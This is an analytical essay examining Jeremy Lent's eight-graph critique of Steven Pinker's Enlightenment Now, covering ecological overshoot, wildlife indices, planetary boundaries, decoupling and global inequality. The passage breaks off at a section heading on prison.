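# Jeremy Lent's critique of Steven Pinker's account of progress

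## Pinker's book, Lent's essay and its reception

*Enlightenment Now: The Case for Reason, Science, Humanism, and Progress* is a 2018 book by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker argues that human life has become longer, healthier, richer, safer and freer over the past few centuries, and that people owe these gains to reason, science and humanism, the ideals he associates with the eighteenth-century Enlightenment. Three months after the book came out, the writer Jeremy Lent posted an essay criticizing it. Lent accepted most of the measured gains but denied that they can last on the present course, that they have been shared fairly, and that free markets produced them. The two men draw opposite advice from much the same historical record, so their dispute bears on whether a civilization that has done well so far should expect to keep doing well.

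### What Pinker claims

Pinker defines progress as a measured rise over time in human well-being. Marian Tupy's review of the book, *Steven Pinker Is Unashamed to Be Optimistic and Pro-Human* (FEE, 2018), lists the preferences behind this definition: life over death, health over sickness, food over hunger, peace over war, literacy over illiteracy, and so on. Tupy is a sympathetic reviewer who edits the website HumanProgress.org, and Pinker is a board member of Human Progress. Hardly anyone disputes the individual items, and most of them can be tracked over time, as Pinker's argument requires.

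Pinker's definition of progress is also less demanding than many of his critics assume. In *Enlightenment Wars*, a long January 2019 reply to critics, he wrote that everything getting better for everyone all the time would be a miracle, not progress. He counts it as progress if most of humanity is better off than before, and he doesn't think further improvement is guaranteed. Bartlett (2019) reported in *Why Do People Love to Hate Steven Pinker?* that Pinker prefers the word "possibilist" to "optimist", and that the term has not caught on.

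Pinker makes his case in the book with 75 graphs. He started with longevity, prosperity and education, then added deaths in war, genocide and violent crime, state oppression (autocracy, the death penalty, laws against homosexuality), bigotry, and happiness. He also charts famine, child mortality, working hours, plane crashes and lightning strikes. His rules for choosing data matter here because Lent tries to refute him using his own methods. Pinker took the most objective measures he could find, such as deaths, which he considered hard to fudge. He used public datasets from universities, governments and bodies such as the United Nations, covered the whole world where figures existed, and plotted each series from its first year to its latest. He avoided numbers from advocacy groups, which he thought benefit when the news is worse.

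Pinker also makes a moral case for counting in *Progress*, an extract adapted from the book. He argues that a count gives every life the same weight, whereas a news story favours whoever is nearby or photogenic.

Pinker's main measure of prosperity is gross domestic product (GDP) per person. GDP is the market value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. It leaves out unpaid housework, and it counts money spent cleaning up an oil spill just as it counts money spent on dinner. Pinker knows it is crude but uses it because it "correlates with every indicator of human flourishing." Lent quotes that line against him, and much of their disagreement depends on it.

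The book's thesis about why life improved is that people who apply knowledge to making one another better off will solve some of their problems, and then have to solve the new ones their solutions create. In *The Enlightenment Is Working*, Pinker (2018) expresses this as an ideal on which the United States was founded, that institutions can channel human ingenuity and benevolence into progress. He also credits industrial capitalism with rescuing humanity from universal poverty.

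Readers tend to call Pinker's outlook techno-optimism, the expectation that new knowledge and technology will solve humanity's main problems, including those technology creates. Bill Gates, who called *Enlightenment Now* his favourite book of all time, broadly shared its techno-optimism. The label fits Pinker well enough if one adds his condition that solutions come only while people keep working on them.

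### Lent's essay

Lent came to the subject from business. New Society Publishers' *Jeremy Lent* lists a Cambridge degree in English literature, a Chicago MBA and a period running an internet company. He founded that company, NextCard, in 1996, and according to IAI's *Jeremy Lent*, it was the first to approve credit card applications online in real time. He then spent nearly ten years researching *The Patterning Instinct* (2017), a history of how cultures make meaning out of patterns and how, in his view, that search for meaning led civilization into a sustainability crisis. He also founded the Liology Institute, a non-profit that promotes a worldview in which humanity could thrive on Earth without exhausting it. Lent had therefore developed his view of where Western civilization was heading before he read Pinker's book.

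Lent's essay, "Steven Pinker's Ideas About Progress Are Fatally Flawed. These Eight Graphs Show Why", appeared on his blog, Patterns of Meaning, on 17 May 2018. The philosopher John Gray, the historian David Bell and the columnist George Monbiot had already harshly criticised Pinker's book, and Lent asks what is left to add. He answers that powerful people listen to Pinker and may take from him a reason to continue practices that "imperil humanity". Lent also thinks Pinker's errors are dangerous because he is right about so much. The good data hides the errors, so somebody has to identify them one at a time.

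The magazine Tikkun later printed Lent's essay, with a new opening paragraph, beside one by the writer Charles Eisenstein, as *What's Wrong With Western 'Progress'?* (2018). Eisenstein accepts that Pinker's statistics are genuine but still distrusts them. In his example, a villager loses his land and goes to work on a plantation, so his cash income rises from nothing to a few dollars a day and the poverty figures improve. The charts leave out things like community and knowledge of local plants. Even literacy is not plainly a gain to Eisenstein, since it has often meant the loss of oral traditions and whole languages. Lent instead promises to meet Pinker "on his own turf", with hard data and a graph for every section, which makes his essay much easier to check than Eisenstein's, and easier to refute.

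Lent first concedes a great deal to Pinker. He calls the 75 graphs "incontrovertible evidence" of centuries of progress, and he lists an "inexorable decline in violence of all sorts" together with gains in health, longevity, education and human rights. Later he adds that life expectancy has more than doubled in a century, that medicine and hygiene have saved billions of lives, and that cheaper food, clothing and artificial light have transformed material life. "Inexorable" is a stronger word than Pinker would use. It is also hard to reconcile with Lent's own third graph, from which he concludes that racist violence against African Americans has not declined at all and has simply moved into national policy.

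| Graph | What it plots | What Lent wants it to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carbon dioxide emissions, available fresh water and ocean dead zones | Humanity is using up the Earth's resources faster than they renew themselves |
| 2 | The abundance of vertebrate animals since 1970 | Other species have paid for human material gains |
| 3 | Incarceration rates of African Americans | Racist violence has taken an institutional form |
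| 4 | Income growth across the world's population, in percentages and in absolute amounts | Percentages hide how much more the richest have gained |
| 5 | World GDP per person beside the Genuine Progress Indicator, which subtracts social and environmental costs | Output has kept rising while genuine progress has fallen since 1978 |
| 6 | Life expectancy against GDP, then against education | Schooling explains better health, and income does not |
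| 7 | Kate Raworth's "doughnut", a ring between a floor of basic needs and a ceiling of ecological limits | There are economic models beyond the choice of capitalism or communism |
| 8 | Web searches for sexist, racist and homophobic jokes | Prejudice falls because progressives push against it |

Lent compiled none of this data himself. Graph 8 is one of Pinker's own, which Lent uses against him. Unlike the rest, Graph 7 shows what an economy should aim for, with present shortfalls and excesses marked, so it can't establish what caused past progress. Two of the other graphs rest on work from the conservation group WWF and from an economist at the charity Oxfam, organizations that campaign on the problems they measure. Pinker's rule would have excluded them. That is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, but although both men argue from data, they don't choose their sources by quite the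 same rules.

The eight graphs serve three claims, and a reader can accept any one of them while rejecting the other two:

- The gains are not sustainable. Lent thinks a growth-based economy must overdraw natural resources, so that some of what looks like income is really debt (graph 1).
- The gains are uneven. Wildlife, black Americans and the world's poor have done far worse than the worldwide averages suggest (graphs 2 to 4).
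- Pinker has the cause wrong. Lent credits schooling, and reformers whom the moderates of their own day scorned, with improvements that Pinker puts down in large part to economic growth (graphs 6 to 8).

Graph 5 is about measurement and lends some support to all three, because if GDP is a poor measure of welfare, rising GDP is weak evidence about how long the gains will last, who got them, or what produced them.

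Even if true, Lent's claims that progress is unsustainable and unequally shared would damage Pinker's thesis less than Lent's title suggests. Pinker defines progress by what has already happened to most of humanity. A bleak forecast doesn't refute that, and neither does a very unequal distribution, provided most people are still better off. Unsustainability would undermine Pinker's advice, which is to keep doing what has worked. Lent's claim about the causes of progress does challenge the thesis itself, though his focus is slightly off, because Pinker's subtitle credits reason, science and humanism and Lent spends most of his effort on capitalism. He has some grounds for this, since he quotes Pinker's remark that the economic benefits of capitalism are "so obvious that they don't need to be shown with numbers", and he fears that most readers will finish the book believing free markets drive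 human progress.

Lent expects that, on the present course, ecological disasters will keep raising the GDP of rich countries until "an imminent collapse of civilization itself." He gives no date or probability for the collapse, and explains how it would happen mainly by analogy with a bank customer who covers each overdraft with a bigger one until the money runs out. He does not discuss artificial intelligence or human extinction, and nothing in the essay commits him to the view that humans will die out.

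### Who read it, and what they made of it

The essay spread quickly, mostly among people inclined to agree. The Daily Alternative recommended it on 19 May, two days after it appeared, in *Does human progress naturally depend on free-market economics?*, which called Lent one of the site's most valued contributors. openDemocracy ran a version on 21 May under the shorter title "Steven Pinker's ideas are fatally flawed". Resilience, Tikkun and the P2P Foundation reprinted it.

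The best-known admirer of Lent's essay was Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* forecast mass famines. Fischer, in *Steven Pinker's ideas about progress are fatally flawed*, thanks Ehrlich for pointing the essay out and prints his comment: "A fine demolition of one of Earth's most dangerous 'intellectuals.'" Ehrlich was not a neutral judge, and he doesn't address any of the essay's eight graphs in the comment.

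In his introduction to the P2P Foundation's reprint, *Steven Pinker's Ideas About Progress Are Fatally Flawed*, Bauwens (2018) strongly recommends Lent but disagrees with him on a central point. Lent writes that progress in the quality of life "did not come about through capitalism". Bauwens thinks capitalism did achieve material improvements for part of the world's population, while labour and other movements kept it tame and regulated, but with growing damage to the environment. This claim is weaker than Lent's and probably easier to defend. It is compatible with part of Pinker's causal account and preserves the concern about sustainability.

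Some readers of a blog by the biologist Jerry Coyne, who admires Pinker, were sceptical of Lent's essay. Coyne's post, Why Evolution Is True's *Pinker's latest TED talk* (2018), does not discuss Lent, but a reader linked to the essay in the comments and asked what others thought. The replies were mostly hostile and hasty. One reader admitted to having only skimmed the essay and decided that Lent "sounds like an ideologue". Others brought up an earlier article by Lent about Richard Dawkins, which Coyne had attacked in Why Evolution Is True's *Predictably, Salon publishes a new Dawkins hit piece* (2017). That dispute has no bearing on Lent's claims about fresh water or incomes.

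A few of the Why Evolution Is True comments were better than that. One reader pointed out that the graphs are other people's work and deserve analysis on their own merits, whatever one thinks of Lent, and doubted whether the income graph handles marginal returns properly. Another granted Lent two serious points: that past progress does not guarantee a secure future where the environment is concerned, and that crediting progress to laissez-faire capitalism could turn into glib boosterism for the powerful. This reader was unsure that either fault was Pinker's. The same reader rejected Lent's charge of inconsistency over racism, fairly, because a person can welcome the decline of prejudice and still dislike some of the methods of present-day activists.

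Pinker never seems to have answered Lent. The appendix to *Enlightenment Wars* lists well over a hundred reviews and commentaries, including the openDemocracy version of Lent's essay. In the text, Pinker responds to John Gray, Alison Gopnik and Henry Kissinger by name, but not to Lent. He says at the outset that he will resist the temptation to correct errors or settle scores, which may fully explain why he doesn't mention Lent there.

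Pinker has made exceptions and replied to other critics. The same month, Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True, carried his answer to the existential-risk scholar Phil Torres, *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). When two other writers accused him of believing in a fixed path to ever greater fulfilment, he retorted in *Steven Pinker replies to our article on progress and meaning* that to call this a straw man would do "a disservice to straw". His silence about Lent does not show surrender or contempt.

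Nobody else appears to have published a point-by-point rebuttal of the essay either. Most replies to Lent's arguments come from writers responding to other people who made the same points. In his own 2019 essay, for example, Pinker acknowledges that he perhaps should have plotted biodiversity and fresh water, as unnamed critics had urged, and Lent's first two graphs plot these.

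## Ecological overshoot and whether the gains can last

Ecological overshoot means using natural resources, or filling the sinks that absorb waste, faster than they renew themselves. A fishing fleet overshoots when it catches more fish each year than the survivors replace. An economy overshoots when it emits more carbon dioxide than forests and oceans take up. People can live well this way for a long time because they are drawing on reserves that built up before their time. Lent can therefore accept nearly all of Pinker's graphs and still doubt that the gains they show will last.

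### Lent's argument

Lent doesn't set out his case in numbered steps, but it comes to four premises:

1. People use nature faster than it renews.
2. The gains in Pinker's graphs depended on that use.
3. The harm arrives late, so life can keep improving while its natural base shrinks.
4. Markets and technology cannot correct the overuse as long as the economy has to keep growing.

If all four claims are true, the gains will end unless the economy changes. Lent's graphs mostly support the claim of overuse. For the claim about growth, he points to incentives. He writes that transnational corporations make up 69 of the world's hundred largest economies and pursue only short-term shareholder value. When fresh water runs low, he says, they buy what remains and sell it in plastic bottles.

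To see how the delay works, suppose a stock of 1,000 units renews by 40 units a year. People use 40 units in the first year, which they could keep doing forever, but their use then grows by 3% a year. After n years the stock is 1,000 + 40n − 40 × (1.03ⁿ − 1) / 0.03.

| Year | Units used | Stock left at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 52 | 941 |
| 20 | 70 | 725 |
| 30 | 94 | 297 |
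| 34 | 106 | 51 |
| 35 | 109 wanted, 91 available | 0 |

Use rises every year, to about 2.65 times its starting level, so a graph of use alone would give no sign of the coming shortage. Even after 25 years, more than half the stock is left. But in year 35 the stock cannot meet demand, and from year 36 people have only 40 units a year, less than two-fifths of what they were used to.

The example keeps renewal at 40 however low the stock falls, which is optimistic because a nearly empty fishery breeds few fish. But it also assumes, pessimistically, that nobody notices the shrinking stock or does anything about it. Lent and Pinker disagree mostly about whether real people will notice and act.

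### The evidence of overuse

Lent's first graph reprints three of the nine charts in *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2017), an article in *BioScience*. More than 15,000 scientists from 184 countries signed the article, which followed up a similar warning from 1992. Lent complains that Pinker "blithely ignores" it. That is unfair, because the article came out only three months before Pinker's book, and Lent himself supposes that Pinker was finishing the manuscript at the time.

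The measures cover roughly the 25 years between the two warnings. *15,000 scientists in 184 countries warn about negative global environmental trends* (2017), a summary from Oregon State University, the lead author's university, lists a 26% fall in fresh water per person, a 75% rise in the number of ocean dead zones (areas with too little oxygen for most animals), and the loss of nearly 300 million acres of forest. The catch of wild fish fell even though fleets worked harder. Annual carbon dioxide emissions rose 62%, according to a news report reposted on the blog Desdemona Despair. Ecozoic Studies notes that the ozone layer was the only measure that improved.

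Some of these numbers are better evidence of overshoot than others. The human population grew by 35% over the same period, and if 35% more people share a fixed supply of water, each person's share falls by 26%. So population growth accounts for the whole drop in Lent's water chart. Less water per person may well be a problem, but the chart doesn't show that people are using water faster than rain replaces it. That is certainly happening in some places, and Lent would have done better to plot falling groundwater there.

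Carbon dioxide is a much better example of overshoot, and here Pinker accepts Lent's premise. In *Enlightenment Environmentalism*, an essay adapted from his book for the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank, Pinker writes that natural sinks cannot keep up with the 38 billion tons people emit each year. Emitting more than the sinks can absorb is overshoot by definition. Before the Industrial Revolution, carbon dioxide made up about 270 parts per million of the air, and it now makes up more than 400.

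### What a 58% fall in wildlife means

Lent's second graph comes from the 2016 edition of the Living Planet Index, which WWF produces with the Zoological Society of London. The index puts the decline in vertebrates since 1970 at 58% overall and 81% in fresh water. Lent takes the freshwater figure to mean that for every five birds or fish in a river or lake in 1970, one is left, but the index can't support that reading.

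Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* that researchers estimate a rate of change for each population they have data on, such as the birds of one species at one site. They then take a weighted geometric mean of those rates. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and it responds to proportional changes, whatever the size of the population.

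Suppose one population falls from 100 animals to 10 while another rises from 10,000 to 10,100. The first is now 0.1 times its old size and the second 1.01 times. The square root of 0.1 × 1.01 is about 0.32, so the index falls 68%, even though the total number of animals has risen by ten.

A few severe declines can also lower the average a lot. If 97 of a hundred equally weighted populations stay the same and three crash from 10,000 animals to one, the index drops 24%. Conservationists have a good reason to build an index this way, since they want to know when a small population is vanishing even if a large one elsewhere is thriving, but the index doesn't measure the total number of animals.

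In the latest edition, the average decline is 73% between 1970 and 2022, across 35,803 populations. Half of those populations were falling, 43% were growing and 7% were stable. Ritchie points out that each edition recalculates the whole trend as new populations enter the data, and that almost none of the change between recent editions reflects recent years. The 15-point difference from Lent's 58% therefore doesn't measure how much wildlife has declined since he wrote.

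Lent misinterpreted what the index measures, but he was right that biodiversity is declining. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) presents the index alongside measures of extinction risk, of how much original biodiversity survives in each region, and of documented extinctions, which are occurring at 100 times the natural rate or more. All of these indicators are getting worse.

As Lent says, a decline in wildlife is a loss for the animals whatever happens to people. But for his argument that progress can't last, wildlife matters only where people depend on it. WWF estimates that about half of world GDP, some $58 trillion in 2023, comes from work that depends in some way on nature. That category is broad, and the estimate doesn't measure how much output would be lost with a given decline in wildlife.

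Lent contrasts the loss of wildlife with a 22-fold rise in world GDP since 1970. That figure makes sense only if it isn't adjusted for inflation, because a real rise of that size would take growth of nearly 7% a year for more than four decades, far more than the world economy has achieved. Real growth has been closer to 3% a year, which amounts to about a fourfold rise. That is still an enormous increase, and it would have been enough to support Lent's contrast.

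### The doughnut and the planet's boundaries

Lent's seventh graph is the "doughnut" drawn by the economist Kate Raworth. The inner ring stands for needs such as food, water and housing, and the outer ring for limits such as a stable climate and healthy oceans. People fall short of their needs if they are inside the inner ring and overshoot the limits if they are beyond the outer one, so a good economy would keep everyone between the two. Pinker's graphs mostly track how close people are to meeting their basic needs, while Lent wants readers to consider the environmental limits as well.

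For the ceiling, researchers use nine planetary boundaries, which mark how far people can push processes such as the nitrogen cycle before they leave the fairly steady conditions of the past 11,700 years. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research assesses them every year, and in PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) it finds that people have crossed seven of the nine. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, lists them by severity:

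| Zone | Boundaries |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows, novel entities (such as synthetic chemicals) |
| Increasing risk | Land use, fresh water, ocean acidification |
| Safe | Ozone layer, aerosols (fine particles in the air) |

We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) reports that all seven breaches are at their highest recorded levels. Ocean acidification joined the list only in 2025. Taken at face value, this supports Lent's claim of overuse far better than either of his first two graphs does.

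The ecomodernists Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist argued in 2012 that six of the planetary boundaries have no global tipping point. Where damage increases gradually, they said, the position of a boundary reflects a preference about how much damage to accept, and local trade-offs are a better guide than a planetary limit. If their objection is sound, each boundary needs to be assessed separately instead of counting how many have been crossed. Climate change would remain a concern either way, because they accepted that the climate has real tipping points.

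### Pinker's answer

Ecomodernism is the view that technology and growing wealth can reduce the damage people do to nature. In the Breakthrough Institute essay, Pinker starts from the idea that some pollution is unavoidable because using energy always creates disorder somewhere. He argues that industry has so far done more good than harm, and that better technology can keep reducing the harm.

Pinker acknowledges that past gains depended on using up nature, writing in his 2019 reply to critics that many of the improvements for humanity came "at the expense of the planet." But he rejects the conclusion that the gains must therefore run out, and he has two arguments against it that Lent never discusses.

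One reply is that as the easy deposits of a metal run down, it gets more expensive, so people use less, dig deeper or switch to something else. In the example above, the users get a warning long before year 35. The other is that, according to Pinker, no single method of growing food has ever been sustainable. Farmers have gone from slash-and-burn to crop rotation to guano to chemical fertilizer, and the supply still grew because people kept moving to a new method when the old one failed. This second point is a good reply to Lent's overdraft analogy, because a customer who keeps finding new and larger sources of income can go on spending for a very long time.

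Both arguments work much better for copper than for carbon. Copper has owners who charge for it, but nobody charges for putting carbon dioxide into the atmosphere unless a government requires it. The price of emitting therefore doesn't rise as the room for more runs out, and the atmosphere has no substitute. This makes emissions and dead zones a good choice for Lent's first graph, whether or not he chose them for this reason.

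But Pinker doesn't leave such problems to the market. He credits regulations, treaties and activists for the cleaner environment, including the 1987 ban on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He also says that decarbonization needs help from policy, and he criticizes the writer Naomi Klein for helping to defeat a carbon tax in Washington State. Lent caricatures this position when he describes ecomodernism as a belief that markets and technical fixes will "magically resolve" everything. To support his fourth premise, Lent would have to show that growing economies can't regulate themselves, and the ozone ban is an example of them doing so.

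Pinker's evidence that the environment is already recovering is more mixed. The Environmental Performance Index, a score that combines air and water quality, forests, fisheries and habitats, improved over a decade or more in 178 of 180 countries. This improvement is compatible with the seven broken boundaries. A country can raise its score by providing clean drinking water and smoke-free kitchens, which save many lives, while carbon dioxide keeps building up in the atmosphere.

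Pinker also notes that population growth, which he calls the main source of pressure on the environment, peaked in 1962 and has slowed sharply since. But the world's population still grew by about two billion between the scientists' two warnings.

Pinker's selection of graphs also deserves some suspicion. He chose one alarming trend, carbon emissions, and four encouraging ones. When he partly conceded the point about biodiversity and fresh water, he explained that his aim in those pages was to push back against fatalism. That aim is reasonable for an essayist, but it fits poorly with his rule elsewhere in the book that the data should determine the story.

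### Monbiot checks the sources

In a column republished by ZNetwork, George Monbiot checked the sources in Pinker's environmental chapter. Pinker had cited the ecologist Stuart Pimm for the claim that the overall extinction rate has fallen by 75%. Monbiot asked Pimm and found that he had not said this. Pinker had taken a seven-word quotation about birds from *The New Yorker* and applied it to all species. Pimm's own research puts extinctions at 1,000 times the natural rate.

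Monbiot found a similar problem with Pinker's account of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report. Pinker says it projected that aluminium, copper and other metals would run out by 1992. Monbiot writes that those figures were illustrations, and that the report actually predicted most such resources would be very expensive in a hundred years. He also disputes Pinker's view that richer countries are cleaner. They have cleaner air and water, but it takes 6.7 hectares of land to supply the average Finn, compared with 0.7 for the average Bangladeshi.

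Monbiot is not neutral, since he praises Lent's book in the same column. But he isn't hostile to technology, and says he is enthusiastic about new nuclear reactors and artificial meat. His corrections remove some of Pinker's evidence that people are already fixing the overuse. Plenty of other evidence remains, such as the fall of almost two-thirds in American emissions of five air pollutants since 1970, while Americans became two and a half times richer. A bad citation about extinctions also can't show that a growing economy is unable to correct itself.

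### Speeding up

Other ecomodernists accept that the damage is severe and conclude that people should innovate faster. The political scientist Rasmus Karlsson makes this case in the Breakthrough Institute's *Doubling Down on Progress*. He compares humanity to an airplane that has nearly used up its runway and has to keep accelerating. He agrees with Lent about the overuse, the "formidable ecological toll" and even the need for radical political change. But he argues that slowing down wouldn't help, because a poorer world would be stuck with today's dirty technologies. He adds that progress isn't automatic and that the state has had to pay for much of the research behind it.

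The airplane comparison is apt and a bit alarming, because a plane that speeds up without taking off crashes harder. The advice to speed up therefore depends on how likely the new technologies are to arrive. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Technology, Stupid*, another friendly response to Pinker, makes this point by counting six technologies in Pinker's climate plan that did not yet exist, and recommends having a Plan B.

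Will Boisvert, a journalist whose argument appears in Scientific American's *Should We Chill Out about Global Warming?*, thinks people can cope with the harm from climate change. He examines a *Lancet* study that forecast 529,000 deaths a year by 2050 from food shortages due to climate change. The study compared a warmer 2050 with a cooler one, and people in both scenarios eat more than they did in 2010. On fresh water, Boisvert points to Israel, where drought led engineers to halve the energy needed to desalinate seawater. His argument challenges Lent's assumption that depleting nature will lower living standards. It is less reassuring for people who can't afford a desalination plant, and the world's average food supply can rise while some regions go hungry.

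### Can growth and damage come apart?

Whether the gains can last depends on decoupling, which is economic growth with less environmental damage. Decoupling is relative if damage falls per unit of output, and absolute if total damage falls. In *Enlightenment Environmentalism*, a later article with the same main title as his essay, Pinker (2021) grants that growth contributes to environmental problems but calls it an essential part of the solution. That can be true only if absolute decoupling happens fast enough.

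Relative decoupling mostly just delays a shortage. In the example of the stock of 1,000 units, if output grows 3% a year while people need 1% less of the stock for each unit of output, the shortage still comes, about nine years later. To avoid it, they would have to cut their use per unit of output by about 2.9% every year. Pinker's graph of carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of GDP shows relative decoupling. That ratio has fallen worldwide for half a century, but total emissions rose for most of that time.

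Rich countries show some absolute decoupling of material use from economic growth, but there is little sign of it worldwide. Pinker cites the environmental scientist Jesse Ausubel, who plotted American use of a hundred commodities and found that 36 had peaked in absolute terms and another 53 might be about to fall. However, a single country's figures can make its resource use look lower than it is if its factories have moved abroad. Worldwide, farmland and wood consumption seem to have levelled off after a long rise, while total water use keeps rising.

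The carbon record is better for individual countries. Researchers at the Breakthrough Institute found 32 countries, including the United States, whose economies grew while their emissions fell, even counting the emissions from making their imports. Over the 14 years to 2019, the cuts ranged from 1% in Norway to 52% in Ireland. Lent wrote that without a change to the growth-based economy, overshoot is "inevitable." The record of these countries doesn't refute him, because they still emit too much, but it does show that economic growth need not raise emissions.

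The world as a whole has barely begun to cut its carbon emissions. Pinker thought in 2018 that they might have levelled off at around 36 billion tons a year. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels this year, down 0.4% on 2025. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles, the technologies Pinker was counting on, met two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, which is a real achievement. But the Iran conflict also cut oil use, probably for a short time, and Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, reports that total emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, will be higher than in any previous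 year.

Pinker himself says that keeping warming to 2°C requires at least halving emissions by mid-century. Starting from 2026, emissions would have to fall by about 2.8% a year. If the economy also grows by 3% a year, carbon per unit of output has to fall by about 5.7% a year. If emissions keep falling at this year's pace of 0.4%, halving them would take more than 170 years.

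## Who gains, how progress is measured and what causes it

Even if economies could grow without overheating the planet, Lent would still object that the gains go mostly to people who are already rich, that GDP overstates its benefits, and that growth didn't make people healthier or kinder. Five of his eight graphs concern these objections, and some are much better than others.

### The elephant graph

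Branko Milanović, a former World Bank economist, ranked the world's people by income and calculated how much income had grown at each point in the ranking between 1988 and 2008. The resulting curve looks like an elephant raising its trunk. Incomes grew strongly for much of the poorer part of humanity and for the top 1%, but not for the middle classes of rich countries.

Lent calls this graph "virtually meaningless" because it plots percentages. He compares a Silicon Valley executive on $200,000 a year with someone living on $2.50 a day. A 10% raise would let the executive buy her daughter a car and give the other person 25 cents more a day. Oxfam economist Muheed Jamaldeen redrew the graph in dollars, and on that measure the top 1% gained nearly 65 times as much as the poorest half of the world.

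Lent concludes that inequality isn't falling but rising "extremely rapidly". Whether he is right depends on what one means by inequality. Relative inequality is the ratio between incomes, and absolute inequality is the gap between them. They can move in opposite directions:

| | Poorer person | Richer person | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 | 49,000 |
| After | 2,000 | 60,000 | 30 | 58,000 |

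The poorer person's income has doubled and the richer person's has risen by a fifth, yet the gap has grown by 9,000. Lent's claim is therefore true of the gap between incomes but not of their ratio. Pinker (2018), in *Enlightenment now*, relies on the Gini index, which depends only on relative incomes and runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all of it. By that measure, he writes, "inequality in the world is declining". Later figures from Milanović support this, showing a fall in the world's Gini index from almost 70 in 1988 to about 60 in 2018.

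It is hard for any economy to grow without increasing absolute inequality. Lent's executive earns about 219 times as much as the poor worker both before and after the raise. To stop the gap from widening, the poor worker would have needed an extra $20,000 a year, a raise of about 2,200%. Pinker, quoted in Center for Jobs' *Steven Pinker Critiques the Inequality Alarmism of Thomas Piketty*, calls rising absolute inequality "almost a mathematical necessity" as a society gets richer.

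Percentages are also well justified, because a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If a 10% raise adds roughly the same amount to anyone's well-being, percentages are a better guide than dollars to whose life has improved.

But dollars matter when asking how much more the poor could have had. If Jamaldeen's figure compares average gains per person, then the top 1% together gained about 1.3 times as much as the poorer half of humanity. Giving half of the top 1%'s gain to the poorer half would have raised the latter's gains by 65%, assuming the economy grew just as fast. I think this is the best argument to draw from Lent's graph, though he doesn't make it.

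Lent also cites Jamaldeen's estimate that the poorest 10% would need more than 250 years to reach today's average income of $11 a day. Estimates like this depend heavily on whether "the current rate" means a percentage or a fixed amount. Someone on $1 a day whose income grows 2% a year reaches $11 in about 121 years. If their daily income instead rises by two cents each year, it takes 500 years.

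### Fewer poor people, or a smaller share?

The anthropologist Jason Hickel raised a related objection in 2019, arguing that the usual poverty line of $1.90 a day was far too low. At $7.40, he said, the number of poor people has risen since 1981, and most of the people who escaped poverty were in China. Pinker's emailed answer appears in Why Evolution Is True's *Is the world really getting poorer?* (2019).

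Pinker replied that the trend is the same wherever one draws the poverty line, because the entire distribution of incomes has shifted. He listed ten poor countries that have cut poverty dramatically, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Vietnam, and pointed out that child mortality, literacy and undernourishment have improved too.

That is a good answer about the share of people in poverty, but Hickel was talking about the number. If a world of 4 billion people, 70% of them poor, grows to 7 billion with 55% poor, the share falls but the number of poor people rises from 2.8 billion to 3.85 billion. The number who aren't poor rises even more, from 1.2 billion to 3.15 billion. Pinker defines progress by whether most of humanity is better off, so he can reasonably prefer the share. But he also wants a count to give every life the same weight, so he shouldn't ignore an extra billion poor people.

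Hickel's deeper complaint, much like Eisenstein's, was that many people without money lived well on common land until colonizers drove them off it. Pinker called this a "romantic fairy tale". One of the blog's readers, an economist, added that historians estimate past poverty from what people produced, not from the coins they held. The reply weakens Hickel's general account, though it doesn't show that every displaced farmer ended up better off.

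There is little doubt that extreme poverty has fallen over the long run. In *The Golden Age of Humanity?*, Pinker and Tupy (2025) put it at 90% of humanity around 1800 and less than 9% now. The poor have gained a great deal compared with their own past, but they have received a small share of the world's economic growth.

### Does inequality hurt anyone?

Pinker doesn't regard inequality as a harm in itself. In an excerpt from the book on Big Think, he tells a Soviet joke about two poor peasants, Igor and Boris, whose only difference is that Boris owns a scrawny goat. A fairy offers Igor a wish, and he wishes for the goat to die. That would make the two men equal without making either better off. Pinker follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in saying that what matters morally is whether each person has enough.

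Pinker adds that people can get rich without making anyone else poorer. If a billion people each pay $10 for a Harry Potter book or film and a tenth goes to J. K. Rowling, she becomes a billionaire and her customers get something they wanted. He admits that not every rich person has made others better off in this way.

Lent answers that more equal societies are healthier. This is the thesis of *The Spirit Level*, a book by the epidemiologists Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett, who argue that competition for status makes people in unequal countries ill. Pinker objects that equal countries such as Sweden are also richer, better educated and better governed than unequal ones such as Brazil. Even among rich countries, he says, the correlation appears or disappears depending on which ones a researcher includes.

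Pinker's main evidence is about happiness. The sociologists Jonathan Kelley and Mariah Evans studied 200,000 people in 68 societies, controlling for income, education and other factors. In developing countries, people in more unequal societies were happier, perhaps because they saw a chance to rise. In most rich countries, inequality made no difference. This evidence is useful, but people can be happy and still die young, so it doesn't settle Lent's claim, which was about health.

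Pinker once agreed with Lent on that point. Williams (2018), in *What Steven Pinker gets wrong about economic inequality and the Enlightenment*, quotes him writing about 16 years earlier that communities with greater inequality have "poor health and shorter life expectancies". Williams goes too far in saying that Pinker now celebrates inequality as "a harbinger of opportunity", since Pinker uses the phrase to explain why people in poor countries may not mind inequality. But Pinker should still have explained such a large change of mind.

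Lent and Pinker agree more about fairness. Both think people object to a rigged system more than to unequal pay, and Pinker recommends electoral finance reform, financial regulation and wider access to education. They differ over whether a country can fix those things while leaving its very large fortunes alone. Pinker argues that the richest donors will get politicians' attention whether they earn 2% of national income or 8%. This argument seems hasty to me, because a donor with four times the money can fund four times as many campaigns.

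### Prison

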